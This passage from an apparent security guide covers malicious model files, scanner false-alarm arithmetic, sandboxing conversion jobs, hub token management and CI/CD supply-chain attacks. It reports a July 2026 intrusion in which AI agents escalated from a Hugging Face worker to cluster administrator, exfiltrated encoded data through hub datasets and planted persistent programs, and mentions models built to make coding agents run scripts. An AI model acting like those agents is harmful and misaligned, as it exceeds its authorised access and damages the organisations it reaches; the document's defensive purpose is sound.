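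In other cases, the malware is in a part of the model file that loaders ignore. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, found two models with a Windows trojan stored after the last of the weights. The files were in GGUF, a format for running language models on one's own computer. Loading such a file does not start the trojan, but the attacker later changed the chat template so that the model would show the user a command that unpacked it. Three other models were designed to make coding agents download and run a script.

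Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November, but on that day KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found an identical copy of one file on Ollama, another model-sharing service. A scan result or removal on one hub does not apply to copies elsewhere.

### Why most flagged files are harmless

Even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious files are rare. In an invented example, a hub holds 100,000 files, of which 10 are malicious, and a scanner detects 90 per cent of malicious files and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. It would flag 9 malicious files and about 1,000 harmless ones.

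The scanner flags 9 of the 10 malicious files and 1 per cent of the 99,990 harmless ones, which is about 1,000. Only 9 of the roughly 1,009 flagged files are malicious, so a flagged file has less than a 1 per cent chance of being malicious. One malicious file is among the roughly 99,000 that pass.

Now suppose that all ten attackers had used the functions that Liu and colleagues found, and that the scanner caught only 11 per cent of them, as the best scanner did in that study. The number of false alarms would stay the same, but a clean result would barely lower the probability that a file is malicious.

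| | 90% detection | 11% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious files flagged | 9 | about 1 |
| Malicious files passed | 1 | about 9 |
| Harmless files flagged | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Chance that a file is malicious before the scan | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance that a file that passes is malicious | 1 in 99,000 | 1 in 11,100 |

Nobody knows the real share of malicious files. Pradhan and colleagues cite one project that found 91 among about 760,000 models, or 12 in 100,000, which is close to the invented rate. ModelTracer found 14 among 12,793, about nine times the rate in that project. Düzgün found five among 3,273,389 repositories, or 0.15 in 100,000. The projects used different tools at different times, and a hub may have removed some malicious models before a scan. Düzgün's scan on 26 November, for instance, came two days after Hugging Face disabled the 13 repositories in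 the JFrog case.

JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* page states that some models marked "Dangerous" on Hugging Face are not malicious, and that some malicious models are not marked. JFrog's scanner adds a second stage, which checks whether any code that runs when a model loads is harmful. JFrog sells the scanner, so an independent comparison would be better evidence that it works.

### What a clean scan justifies

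Pradhan and colleagues argue that adding names to a scanner's list doesn't fix the underlying problem, since attackers can choose from over a hundred public Python packages that run code. Defenders reply that most attackers don't have months to study a scanner, as researchers do. Some of the malicious models that earlier projects collected called well-known system functions directly, which a simple denylist catches. Scanners also improve. After researchers showed that scanners missed a second pickle hidden behind the first, developers changed them to read both. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* describes similar work on detecting code that reaches a dangerous function through another library.

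Scanning is worthwhile because it takes little effort, removes crude attacks, and forces other attackers to do more work. But a clean result justifies only moving a file on to the next check, not setting the remote-code flag, opening a pickle file without restrictions, or loading the file on a machine that holds credentials.

False alarms are also much less trouble for a team than for a hub. At the invented 1 per cent rate, a team that takes in 200 files a year would see about two, so it can afford to reject a flagged file until somebody explains the result. The following rules make the scan more useful:

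- **Scan the downloaded copy.** A warning on the hub's web page reaches only people who look at the page, and may concern a different revision. Nguyen and colleagues traced flagged models into 185 software packages and over 1,200 Spaces.
- **Count an incomplete scan as a failure.** This includes errors, timeouts, archives the scanner could not open and formats it does not support.
- **Use scanners that work differently.** Two denylists may share the same gaps, so a model scanner and an antivirus program are a better pair.
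- **Record what the result covers.** The record needs the scanner's name and version, the date, the commit hash and the files examined. "No findings in three safetensors files" is more accurate than "safe".
- **Repeat the scan after updates.** A file that passed last year may fail now because the scanner has improved, so the team should rescan its mirror whenever it installs a new version.

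## Isolating the jobs that open untrusted files

Scanners miss some malicious files, and a team sometimes has to run a publisher's code to convert a model or dataset it needs. It is safest to assume that one of these files will eventually run hostile code, so the team should open untrusted files in a job that holds no secrets and can't reach other systems.

Hugging Face's processing workers fell short of that in July 2026. The agents got into one through a malicious dataset and found credentials that let them into several internal clusters (groups of machines that run containers, which are packaged programs kept apart from one another). According to Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, they went from one container to administrator rights over multiple clusters in about thirteen hours. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*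 concludes that once the agents could run code, they advanced mainly by using exposed service credentials.

### Separate downloading from opening

A job that downloads a file needs the network, but a job that opens one usually doesn't. Splitting the work keeps the publisher's code off the network:

1. The fetching job downloads the pinned revision and stores it without opening anything. If the publisher restricts access to the model, this job holds an access token that can read only that repository.
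2. The opening job has no network and no credentials. It loads the download from a read-only folder and writes the result to an empty folder as safetensors or Parquet.
3. The checking job runs on another machine. It examines the result and copies it to the internal mirror if it passes.

Custom code that downloads more files when it starts will fail in the opening job. The failure shows the reviewer that the pinned revision is incomplete. The reviewer can then add the missing files to the fetching job, each with its own hash.

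With Docker, a common tool for running containers, the opening job could look like this:

```bash
docker run --rm --network none --read-only \
  --user 10001 --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --memory 16g --pids-limit 256 --tmpfs /tmp \
  -v /srv/incoming:/in:ro -v /srv/result:/out \
  convert-image python convert.py /in /out
```

The most valuable setting is `--network none`, which cuts the container off from the hub, internal systems and the cloud provider's metadata service. The other settings make the container's own files read-only, run the program as an ordinary user without special privileges, and limit its memory and number of processes.

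Isolating a job takes more setup in Kubernetes, the software that manages many container clusters. The team has to write a network policy that denies all outbound traffic and install a network plugin that enforces it. Without such a plugin, Kubernetes accepts the policy but doesn't apply it. By default, Kubernetes also gives every pod (one or more containers that run together) a token for the cluster's control interface. Setting `automountServiceAccountToken: false` prevents this.

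### What the opening job must not have

The team should check the container image as well as the environment variables for long-lived secrets, because a build may have left a key in the image. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026), from a company that sells credential-management software, points out that environment variables have no access control, expiry or record of who read them. Every program the job starts also inherits the variables.

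**The cloud metadata service.** The simplest protection is to give the machine no cloud role, so the service has no keys to give out. Otherwise the network must block the service's address. Hatagale also suggests requiring the newer version of Amazon's service and setting its hop limit to 1, so that its replies expire before they reach a container. The hop limit doesn't protect a container that shares the machine's network connection.

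The address check that blocked the agents' first attempts is not enough, because once the agents were running their own code in the worker, they could contact the service directly.

A job that opens untrusted files should not run in a privileged container, which has nearly all the powers of the machine's administrator. The job's container should also have no access to the machine's folders, its network connection or the Docker control socket, because any of these can give it much the same powers.

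In July the agents spread programs that restarted themselves across eleven machines. Deleting the containers would not have removed these programs, and Hugging Face had to rebuild the machines. After a job has run unknown code, the whole machine should be deleted rather than reused for other jobs.

### Checking what comes out

Hostile code in the opening job can write anything to the output folder, so the checking job should treat the result as another untrusted download. It should accept only expected file names and refuse symbolic links. For a model, it compares the name, number type and shape of each tensor with the published design. For a dataset, it checks the data against the declared schema.

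Transformers needs only a short `format` entry in a safetensors file's metadata, so the check can reject any other metadata. The job's log is also untrusted, so nobody should run a command that appears in it.

These checks can't show that the weights are the publisher's. Hostile code could change the values without changing any tensor's shape, so the team still has to test how the model behaves.

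### Containers, hardened containers and small virtual machines

An ordinary container shares the machine's kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on it. Code in the container that exploits a kernel flaw can therefore take over the machine. The restrictions in the Docker command give that code fewer ways to exploit such a flaw.

Hardened containers put another layer between a program and the real kernel. The best-known example is Google's gVisor, which handles most of the program's operating-system requests and passes only a few to the kernel. Programs that make many small file or network requests run noticeably slower under gVisor, while pure calculation hardly slows down.

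A small virtual machine has its own kernel, and the processor's virtualisation features separate it from the host. Firecracker, which Amazon built for its Lambda service, can start one in well under a second. Kata Containers lets Kubernetes use virtual machines. Both need a physical server or a cloud machine type that allows one virtual machine inside another.

Graphics processors complicate the choice, because code in a container usually calls the graphics driver in the host's kernel. The software that connects containers to NVIDIA's processors has also had flaws. One of them, CVE-2025-23266, let a malicious container image take over the host until NVIDIA fixed it in version 1.17.8 of its container toolkit.

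| Option | What hostile code must defeat | Cost | Graphics processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's kernel, or a mistake in the settings | Almost none | Best support, but exposes the host's driver |
| Hardened container (gVisor) | gVisor, then the host's kernel | Slower file and network work | NVIDIA only for most purposes, with certain driver versions; still exposes the host's driver |
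| Small virtual machine | The virtualisation layer | Some memory and start-up time; suitable hardware | Kata can assign a whole processor to one machine; Firecracker's original design left them out |
| Rented cloud machine, deleted after one job | The cloud provider's virtualisation | A minute or more to start; the price of a whole machine | Any that the provider rents |

Most jobs that open untrusted files don't need a graphics processor. Converting weights or a dataset means reading data and writing it out again, which an ordinary processor does well. A small virtual machine is the best choice for these jobs, and gVisor is a reasonable substitute where the hardware doesn't support one. If a team must run a model with its publisher's custom code on a graphics processor, it should rent a machine for that one job and give the machine no cloud role.

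trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* shows that the July agents rarely needed another software flaw after they first ran code. They used credentials that the worker could read or request. A stronger container, or even a small virtual machine, would not by itself have stopped them if it had the same network access. Removing credentials and network access should therefore come before choosing a container.

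### How the July 2026 agents moved through the clusters

The times below come from Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), as Delinea and noze report them. Hugging Face was the victim, and noze noted when the reconstruction was published that no outside investigation had confirmed it.

At 10:10 UTC on 11 July, the agents read the Kubernetes token in the worker's pod. They also obtained cloud credentials from the metadata service and used them to log in to the cluster's control interface as the node, the machine running the pod. The interface then issued them 24-hour tokens for a storage driver, which attaches disks to containers. The driver had permission to create pods anywhere in the cluster, and no rule rejected privileged ones. At 19:53 the agents created a privileged pod with the node's file system attached and took full control of the node.

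They then moved faster, and six minutes later they logged in to an internal database with a password from the worker's environment. Between 20:23 and 21:32 they read the cluster's stored secrets, including one object that held 136 keys. One of these keys let them add their own devices to the company's private network, which they did 181 times during the campaign.

Another key belonged to a connector that gave access to the clusters. Hugging Face had used the same credential for all of them and put the connector in `system:masters`, a built-in Kubernetes group with unlimited rights. At 22:43 the agents used that credential to become administrators of two clusters within one second. They also took the private key that signs identity tokens, which let them create valid tokens whenever they wanted.

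The agents took almost ten hours to get from the pod's token to control of the node, and less than three more to reach the connector. The most important controls are therefore those that protect the node.

| What the agents used | Control that would have stopped the step | Change Hugging Face reports |
|---|---|---|
| Node credentials from the metadata service | No route from pods to the service | Blocked it for all pods |
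| A storage driver's right to create privileged pods | A rule that rejects such pods; narrower rights for the driver | Stricter admission controls; rebuilt nodes, and wiped and rebuilt one core cluster |
| A database password in the worker's environment | A short-lived credential, issued to one job and expiring soon after | Replaced credentials; more services now prove their identity instead of storing a password |
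| 136 keys in one object | Separate objects and permissions; a separate cluster for untrusted files | Replaced all infrastructure credentials, even on clusters the agents had not entered |
| The private-network key | A single-use key, accepted only from expected machines | Replaced the key; committed to tighter checks on where credentials are used |
| The shared connector | A different credential for each cluster, with limited rights | Shut the connector down and began rebuilding it |
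| The signing key | A key that no program can read, behind a service that checks each request | Replaced the key |

Anzenna, a security vendor, notes that the list of fixes in the later timeline omits the rule against privileged pods. Only Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July mentions "stricter admission controls", and it does not specify what they reject. A team that copied only the timeline's list would miss one of the most important fixes. Anzenna recommends turning on "restricted", a built-in Kubernetes policy level that rejects privileged pods.

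Encrypting the stored secrets would not have protected the signing key, because the cluster decrypts a secret for any account that has permission to read it. A cloud key service can hold the key so that no program can copy it. trackr.live warns that this is only half the solution, since an attacker who controls a program allowed to use the key can ask the key service to sign anything. A small separate service should check who a token is for and how long it lasts before requesting the signature.

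Tailscale, whose software runs the private network, found no flaw in its product and blamed a reusable, long-lived key. Among other remedies, it suggested a proxy that adds the credential to each request, so the job never holds it. Tailscale sells such a proxy, but the idea is sound for jobs that must use a protected service. Hostile code can still send any request that the proxy accepts, so the proxy needs narrow permissions too.

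Several of Hugging Face's limits worked. According to Delinea, the node's cloud permissions blocked every change the agents tried to make, and the agents could not reach the hub's main database because it accepted connections only from listed addresses. Neither limit required anyone to notice the attack. Hugging Face's monitoring connected the warning signs but failed to alert the staff on call.

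### When a permitted address carries the stolen data

Some jobs need network access, such as those running an old loading script that fetches its data from a website. The usual safeguard is an outbound allowlist, which limits the job to named hosts. For downloads from Hugging Face, AWS's *Hugging Face Hub model deployment failures* lists `*.huggingface.co` and `*.hf.co`.

The hub accepts uploads as well as downloads, so a filter that allows the hub by host name alone can't stop code from uploading stolen data to a dataset there. Keeping the team's own token out of the job doesn't prevent this, because the code can carry the attacker's token.

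The July agents sent data out this way. Schneier on Security reproduces Hugging Face's explanation that the agents' command output left through the hub's API and datasets they controlled, where they could read it. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes two public repositories where the agents stored 544 objects, including attack tools and stolen files, all uploaded in under nine hours. When the agents could not connect to an outside address directly, they relayed requests through a public Space. Spaces run under `hf.space`, a domain that a loading job has no reason to reach.

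Inspecting the traffic for secrets would probably have missed most of them, because the agents compressed and scrambled their data. Hugging Face's first scan of the logs found only about a quarter of the secrets that it later recovered after reproducing the encoding. A limit on outgoing data can stop the theft of a large model but not of an access token, which is only a few dozen characters long. Code can also hide a token in a domain name that it looks up, so the job should not be able to look up arbitrary names.

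Replacing the hub with an internal mirror closes the upload route if jobs can only read from the mirror. However, GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) explains that a job that takes over a permitted service can reach whatever that service can. The Artifactory server that the July agents exploited was the only service on their allowlist, and they gained its internet access within an hour. A mirror that serves untrusted jobs should only store files, and a separate system should fetch them.

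If a job must contact the hub directly, a proxy can decrypt its traffic and permit only download requests for one named repository. The proxy takes effort to maintain, and code can still hide small amounts of data in the addresses it requests. Putting only public files in the job protects better. Outbound limits are worthwhile even then, because the July agents used a stranger's poorly protected test server as their base for attacking Hugging Face.

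### Tests that show the isolation works

The team should run these tests with a harmless program, using the same image and settings as the real job. Each network test should first succeed in an ordinary job, because a broken test program would also fail to connect.

1. List the environment variables and search the job's files for tokens and keys, including the Kubernetes token. The job should contain none.
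2. Request the metadata service's address, which is 169.254.169.254 on most clouds. The request should fail.
3. Look up an outside website, then try to connect to the hub, an internal database and the cluster's control interface. All of these should fail in the opening job.
4. If the job uses an allowlist, upload a harmless file to a test dataset with a token made for the purpose. The upload should fail, while the approved download still works.
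5. Try to create a privileged pod and a pod that mounts a folder from its node. The cluster should reject both. Hatagale recommends using `kubectl auth can-i create pods` to check what a storage driver's account may do across the whole cluster, and other service accounts deserve the same check.
6. Leave a marker file on the machine and start another job. The new job should not find it.
7. Give the checking job a pickle file with a `.safetensors` extension, a symbolic link and a table with an extra column. It should refuse all three.

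The attempts to reach the metadata service and to create a privileged pod should also page someone. Elastic recommends watching for workers that start a command shell or a download tool. A conversion job normally needs neither, so false alarms should be rare. The team should repeat the tests whenever it changes the image, the network plugin or the cluster's permissions.

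## Issuing, storing and retiring hub access tokens

A job that opens untrusted files can do without a token, but a program needs one to download a private or access-restricted model, and a publisher needs one to upload. An organisation therefore has to decide what each token can access, where staff store it and when it stops working. Counts of leaked tokens suggest that many people skip these decisions.

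### How many tokens have leaked

Lanyado, working for the company Lasso Security, made an early count of exposed hub tokens in November 2023 (*+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, 2023). He searched GitHub and Hugging Face for text in the format of a hub token. GitHub showed only the first 100 matches for each search, so he repeated the search with different pairs of first letters until he had them all. He then checked each candidate with the hub's `whoami` function, which reports whether a token works, who owns it and what it can do.

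Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso, found 1,681 working tokens, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Google. Of these tokens, 655 had write permission, and 77 could write to an organisation's repositories. To show that the write access worked, he created a model repository called "test" inside Meta's official meta-llama account. Lasso sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in such findings, but Lanyado checked that every token worked, which few later surveys do. The number of exposed tokens was probably higher, because he could find only those in public text on two websites.

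Many of the organisations revoked their tokens on the day they were told of the exposure. In a statement quoted in TechTarget's *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens jeopardized GenAI models*, Hugging Face said it was working with GitHub to keep valid tokens out of public repositories.

The largest recent survey is GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), which covers about 1.94 billion commits to public GitHub repositories in 2025. GitGuardian, which sells software that detects leaked secrets, found 1,275,105 secrets for AI services, 81 per cent more than in 2024. It also found that Hugging Face tokens leaked over 130,000 times, about as often as the year before.

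Lanyado counted 1,681 tokens that worked when he tried them. GitGuardian counted 130,000 leaks and did not publish how many of the Hugging Face tokens still worked, so the difference between the two figures does not measure growth.

GitGuardian's growth rates also need careful reading. It reports 28,649,024 secrets of all kinds for 2025, which it calls a rise of 34 per cent. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), a paper on how AI agents handle credentials, quotes GitGuardian's earlier figure of 23,770,171 for 2024, which would make the rise only about 21 per cent. GitGuardian has presumably recounted 2024 with newer detection rules. It also reports that commits grew by 43 per cent, so at either growth rate developers leaked fewer secrets per commit in 2025 than in 2024.

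Leaked secrets stay useful to thieves because owners often fail to revoke them. According to a daily.dev summary of the GitGuardian report, 64 per cent of the valid secrets that leaked in 2022 had not been revoked by 2026. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) examined 10 million popular websites as they ran and found 1,748 working keys for 14 services. Two weeks after the researchers alerted the owners, about half the keys were still exposed.

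In the July 2026 intrusion, according to the report that OpenAI published in August, its agents used credentials that third parties had exposed publicly.

### What a thief can do with each kind of token

Hugging Face's *User access tokens* lists three kinds of token. A read token gives read access to every repository the user can read, including the private repositories of any organisation the user belongs to. A write token also gives write access to every repository the user can change. A fine-grained token covers only the repositories and actions that the user selects.

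The harm from a stolen read or write token depends on what its owner can access. An administrator's write token may give a thief access to everything a laboratory publishes, while a student's may only give access to two abandoned experiments.

Since June 2026, organisations on Hugging Face's Enterprise plan have also been able to create service accounts. Hugging Face's *Changelog* describes these as identities that belong to the organisation rather than a person and use only fine-grained tokens.

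| Token | What a thief can do | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Copy every private model and dataset the owner can open | Experiments by someone with few private repositories |
| Write | Copy the same files, publish in the owner's name, and replace models or datasets that other people load | Hard to justify, since a fine-grained token can also write |
| Fine-grained, reads one repository | Copy that repository | A server that loads one restricted model |
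| Fine-grained, writes to one repository | Replace that model or dataset | Uploads by hand |
| Fine-grained, inference only | Run models on paid services in the owner's name | A demo application |
| Service account | Anything its administrators allowed | Automated jobs that must outlast any one employee |

Lanyado's tokens, which illustrate the first two rows, gave access to more than ten thousand private models and allowed changes to 14 datasets that had tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads a month. A thief can replace a popular model for everyone who hasn't pinned a hash just by uploading a new revision to the `main` branch.

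A fine-grained token can still have broad permissions. In July 2026 Hugging Face added preset permission sets, and its *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026) lists one called Full Access. An organisation that accepts only fine-grained tokens still needs someone to check their permissions.

Old types of token can also keep working after their announced end. By 2023 Hugging Face had deprecated organisation-owned tokens, and its Python library refused them at login. Lanyado changed the library's login function and downloaded a private Microsoft model with one of these tokens, because the hub itself still accepted it for reading. Hugging Face closed this gap after he reported it.

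In 2024 Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to the secrets that developers had stored for their Spaces. Its *Space secrets leak disclosure* announced that the company had removed organisation tokens and planned to deprecate the ordinary read and write tokens "in the near future". Hugging Face's documentation still listed read and write tokens in August 2026, so it is up to each team to stop using them.

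Programs that transfer large files also receive a token for the hub's storage system. Hugging Face's *Xet documentation* explains that the hub issues this token for a single repository and branch or revision, and only if the program's main token already grants that access. Leaking a storage token is therefore less serious than leaking the main token used to obtain it.

ModelScope and other hubs have their own token settings. Before using one of these hubs, a team should find out whether its tokens allow writing, which repositories they cover and whether they expire.

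### Where tokens leak

| Place | How the token gets there | Prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Notebook | Someone types it into a cell, or a cell prints it, and the file saves both | Use the notebook service's secret store; clear the output before sharing |
| Committed file | A script or configuration file contains it, and the history keeps it after someone deletes the line | Scan before each commit; revoke any token that gets through |
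| Container layer | A build copies in a token file, and an earlier layer keeps it after a later step deletes it | Use Docker's secret mounts, which expose a file to one build step only |
| Log | A program prints its environment, or someone types the token into a command | Pass the token in a file; mask it in log output |
| Local cache | The hub's login command saves it beside the downloaded models | Keep that folder private; log out on shared machines |
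| Hosted demo application | The code contains it, or the application prints it to a log that visitors can read | Give it a token with very little scope; read the logs as a logged-out visitor |

GitHub's push protection blocks an upload if it recognises a secret, but GitGuardian found that keys from newer AI companies are much more likely to get past it. Secrets need proper storage even when the repository is private. According to daily.dev, GitGuardian found that internal repositories were six times as likely as public ones to contain a secret in their code.

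Configuration files for AI tools are a newer source of leaked secrets. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to outside tools. It also found that commits co-written by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, leaked secrets at about twice the usual rate. It attributes this to faster work that repeats old habits, not to a fault in one assistant.

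Research groups often leak tokens through the local cache by accident. They set `HF_HOME` to a shared disk so that colleagues can reuse large downloads, but this also moves the saved token there. `HF_HUB_CACHE` is the better choice for sharing a cache because it moves only the downloaded files.

Demo applications can leak tokens even when their developers follow the official advice to enter secrets in the platform's settings instead of the code. *Your Space is My Zone* analysed 972,546 public applications on Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope, collected between September 2024 and December 2025. Automated analysis flagged 936 of them, about 0.1 per cent, that had followed the advice but still potentially leaked credentials through public logs. The researchers checked a sample by hand and confirmed many of the leaks. Developers would not see the problem by reading the code.

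### The life of a token, in order

1. Create a separate token for each use. Hugging Face suggests one for a laptop, one for a notebook and one for a server, so that the owner can cancel any of them without stopping the rest.
2. Give it the narrowest scope that works. Public models need no token, so the program can pass `token=False` to stop the library attaching a saved login. For a restricted model, a member of the organisation requests access and then creates a fine-grained token that reads only that model.
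3. Set an expiry date. According to Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers*, a personal token works until somebody revokes it. CircleCI's *New Expiry Requirements for Personal API Tokens* shows a stricter approach, in which the build service refuses to create a token without an expiry date at most a year away. On Hugging Face the team has to record a date itself and have a script or a calendar enforce it. Ninety days is a reasonable start for a token on a server. Build jobs can avoid stored tokens altogether, since Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026) introduced short-lived ones for them.
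4. Store it in a secrets manager, a service that encrypts secrets, releases them only to approved programs and can record each request. AMD, for example, has a secrets store for Hugging Face tokens in its AI Workbench and tells users not to put tokens in code or configuration files. Hostile code can still read the token from a program that has received it, so good storage doesn't make a broad scope acceptable.
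5. Name an owner, who knows what will break when the token stops working. A job that uses an employee's personal token may fail when that employee leaves. A service account solves this, but someone still has to answer for it.
6. Review its use every quarter. The review should look for tokens that nobody uses, that reach more than they need or that have passed their date. After the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face advised all users to replace their tokens and check recent activity on their accounts.
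7. Revoke it when the use ends, the owner leaves or anyone suspects a leak.

To replace a token safely, the owner creates the new token, installs it, confirms that nothing still uses the old one, and then deletes it. Owners who delete the old token first cause an outage, and after one or two outages they tend to stop replacing tokens.

Long-lived secrets accounted for 60 per cent of the policy breaches that GitGuardian counted, and publicly leaked secrets for 5 per cent. These shares depend on which rules an organisation checks, but they suggest that people neglect step 3 most.

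Paid plans help with step 6. Hugging Face's *Tokens Management* describes how administrators can see every token with access to their organisation and set a policy that requires their approval for each fine-grained token. The policy also blocks ordinary read and write tokens. However, fine-grained tokens that administrators create are approved automatically, and nobody is notified. Administrators' tokens can do the most damage, so a second administrator should check them by hand.

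### Making sure a revoked token is dead

An administrator of a Hugging Face organisation can "revoke" a member's token, which blocks it from that organisation permanently, or "deny" it, which blocks it until an administrator reverses the decision. Neither action is enough for a leaked token, because it still works everywhere else.

The owner can delete or refresh the token in their account settings, after which the old token no longer works anywhere. If the owner is unavailable, anyone who has the token's value can send it to the hub's `/api/credentials/revoke` address, and the hub will cancel the token and e-mail the owner. The address accepts several tokens in one request, so a team can connect its secret scanner directly to it.

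The hub gives the same reply whether or not the token existed, which prevents thieves from using the address to test tokens. A team therefore gets no confirmation that it sent the right value, so it should try the old token with `whoami` afterwards and expect an error. Deleting the notebook or commit that contained the token does not revoke the token.

Changing who owns a resource doesn't necessarily end old access. *Your Space is My Zone* found that a separate kind of token, which Hugging Face issues to people opening a private Space, stayed valid after the Space changed hands. A former owner could therefore create tokens in advance and use them to get back in. The researchers reported the flaw to Hugging Face. A team that takes over a Space should replace every secret in it before using it.

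### Comparing a broad token with a narrow one

Suppose a team uses one write token for all 40 of its repositories and replaces it once a year. It could instead use tokens that can each write to one repository and last 15 minutes. The yearly token lasts 525,600 minutes, which is 35,040 times as long. Multiplying the number of repositories a token can write to by the number of minutes it lasts gives a rough measure of exposure.

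| Token | Repositories | Minutes valid | Repository-minutes | Compared with the narrowest token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year, all repositories | 40 | 525,600 | 21,024,000 | 1,401,600 times |
| One year, one repository | 1 | 525,600 | 525,600 | 35,040 times |
| One hour, one repository | 1 | 60 | 60 | 4 times |
| 15 minutes, all repositories | 40 | 15 | 600 | 40 times |
| 15 minutes, one repository | 1 | 15 | 15 | 1 |

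The one-hour row matches the lifetime of the tokens that Hugging Face issues to build jobs for publishing. Shortening a token's lifetime from a year to an hour removes nearly all of the exposure, and shortening it further to 15 minutes removes little more.

The 1.4 million figure overstates how much safer the narrow token is, because it ignores how thieves behave. Malicious code that runs while a model loads can steal a token and use it within the first minute. Uploading a small Python file takes seconds, so a 15-minute lifetime gives no protection against this attack. The narrow token helps only by limiting the thief to altering one repository instead of 40.

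The table also assumes that an attacker steals only one token. An attacker who stays on the machine can take each new token as it arrives, and 35,040 consecutive tokens cover a year. PyPI, which issues similar short-lived tokens to Python package publishers, warns that an attacker can also steal the job's proof of identity and use it to create tokens until the proof expires.

Revoking a leaked token quickly also narrows the gap. If the team revokes the one-year token ten days after it leaks, the thief has had 14,400 minutes to use it, which is 960 times as long as 15 minutes, rather than 35,040 times.

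One model with a million downloads may also matter more than the other 39 repositories together. The damage also outlasts the token, because anyone who copied a private model still has it, and a malicious revision stays on `main` until somebody removes it.

A short lifetime helps most with tokens that leak into files. If someone publishes a notebook in March and a thief finds it in June, a 15-minute token in it is useless, while a one-year token probably still works. A narrow scope limits the damage whether the thief uses the token immediately or months later. A team that can't fix everything at once should start by replacing its broad write tokens with fine-grained ones, beginning with those on machines that load other people's models.

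## Keeping credentials safe in CI/CD pipelines

Build servers also load other people's models, and many hold a token that can publish. A pipeline consists of jobs, each a list of steps that run on a machine called a runner. On GitHub Actions, GitHub's pipeline service, a team describes its jobs in a workflow file. Many steps are ready-made components, called actions, that other people publish. One job may run several actions, hundreds of packages and the code of the model under test, all on a machine that holds the team's credentials.

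Attackers don't need a particular target. Upwind's *hackerbot-claw Operation Review* describes a bot that scanned public repositories for badly designed workflows, opened pull requests (proposed code changes) that exploited them, and logged each success. The bot relied on mistakes such as giving a job too many permissions or inserting an outsider's branch name into a command, not on unknown software flaws.

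### How a credential travels through a job

Suppose a team stores a Hugging Face write token as a GitHub secret and uses it only in the last step of a job, to upload a model. An attacker can steal the token at five points.

1. **The secret store.** GitHub encrypts the token and does not display it again. But anyone who can push a branch to the repository can usually add a workflow that sends the token elsewhere, so a stolen developer login also exposes the pipeline's secrets.
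2. **The runner's memory.** GitHub sends the runner the secrets that the job's steps refer to, and a program called Runner.Worker holds them in memory. Code in any step can read that memory, because programs on GitHub's Linux runners can become administrator without a password. Using the token only in the last step therefore doesn't protect it from code in the first.
3. **The environment.** The last step receives the token as an environment variable, which the upload tool's own dependencies can read too.
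4. **The disk.** GitHub's checkout action, which copies the source code to the runner, by default saves the job's own GitHub token for later steps. GitHub deletes its runners after each job, but a team's own runner may keep such files for the next one.
5. **The logs.** GitHub masks secrets that it recognises in the log. Code that encodes a secret before printing it can get past the mask, and on a public repository strangers can read the log.

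When several jobs share a cache of downloaded packages to save time, hostile code in a test job can leave an altered package there for the release job to install.

### Three attacks from 2024 and 2025

| Attack | Cause | Reach | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics, an image-recognition package, December 2024 | A workflow ran an outsider's branch name as a command, and the attacker then poisoned a cache | Four malicious releases that mined cryptocurrency | The maintainers withdrew the releases, corrected the workflow and revoked an old PyPI token |
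| tj-actions/changed-files, a GitHub action, March 2025 | An attacker with a stolen token moved the action's version tags to malicious code | More than 23,000 repositories used the action, though far fewer leaked secrets into public logs | GitHub removed the code, the maintainers restored the tags, and users replaced their secrets |
| Shai-Hulud, a worm on the JavaScript package site npm, September and November 2025 | Infected packages stole tokens and used them to publish more infected packages | Over 500 packages in September and several hundred in November | npm removed the packages and restricted long-lived tokens |

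The Ultralytics case is the most useful for a team that publishes models. The project's release job already used short-lived credentials, so it had no stored token to steal. The attacker instead changed what the job built, and the project's own workflow published the first two malicious releases. The attacker published the other two with an older PyPI token that nobody had deleted.

### A poisoned security scanner, March 2026

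In March 2026 a group called TeamPCP used Trivy to compromise LiteLLM. Trivy is an open-source scanner that many teams run in their pipelines to find known vulnerabilities. LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program use language models from many companies, so the machines that run it often hold keys to several paid services.

PipeBreach's *TeamPCP Part II* (2026) dates the start of the attack to 27 February, when a pull request got one of Trivy's workflows to run an outsider's code with the project's own credentials. Trivy's maintainers later replaced their credentials, but not all at once, and the attackers kept access for 18 days.

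On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4, and moved version tags of the actions that install and run it. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that they moved 75 of the main action's 76 tags, while PipeBreach counts 82 moved tags across two actions. The attackers read secrets from Runner.Worker's memory, the second point in the list above.

LiteLLM's pipeline ran the poisoned scanner, and the attackers obtained its PyPI publishing credentials. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that they uploaded version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, that 1.82.8 was also malicious, and that PyPI blocked the package about three hours later. The malicious code collected credentials, installed a backdoor and tried to spread through Kubernetes clusters. BoostSecurity identifies one of the malicious files as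 `litellm_init.pth`. Python can run code from `.pth` files whenever it starts, even if no program imports the package.

LiteLLM gets roughly 3.4 million downloads a day, according to Snyk, or about 425,000 in an average three hours. That is an upper limit on the number of victims, because the count includes older versions and repeated downloads by the same build systems.

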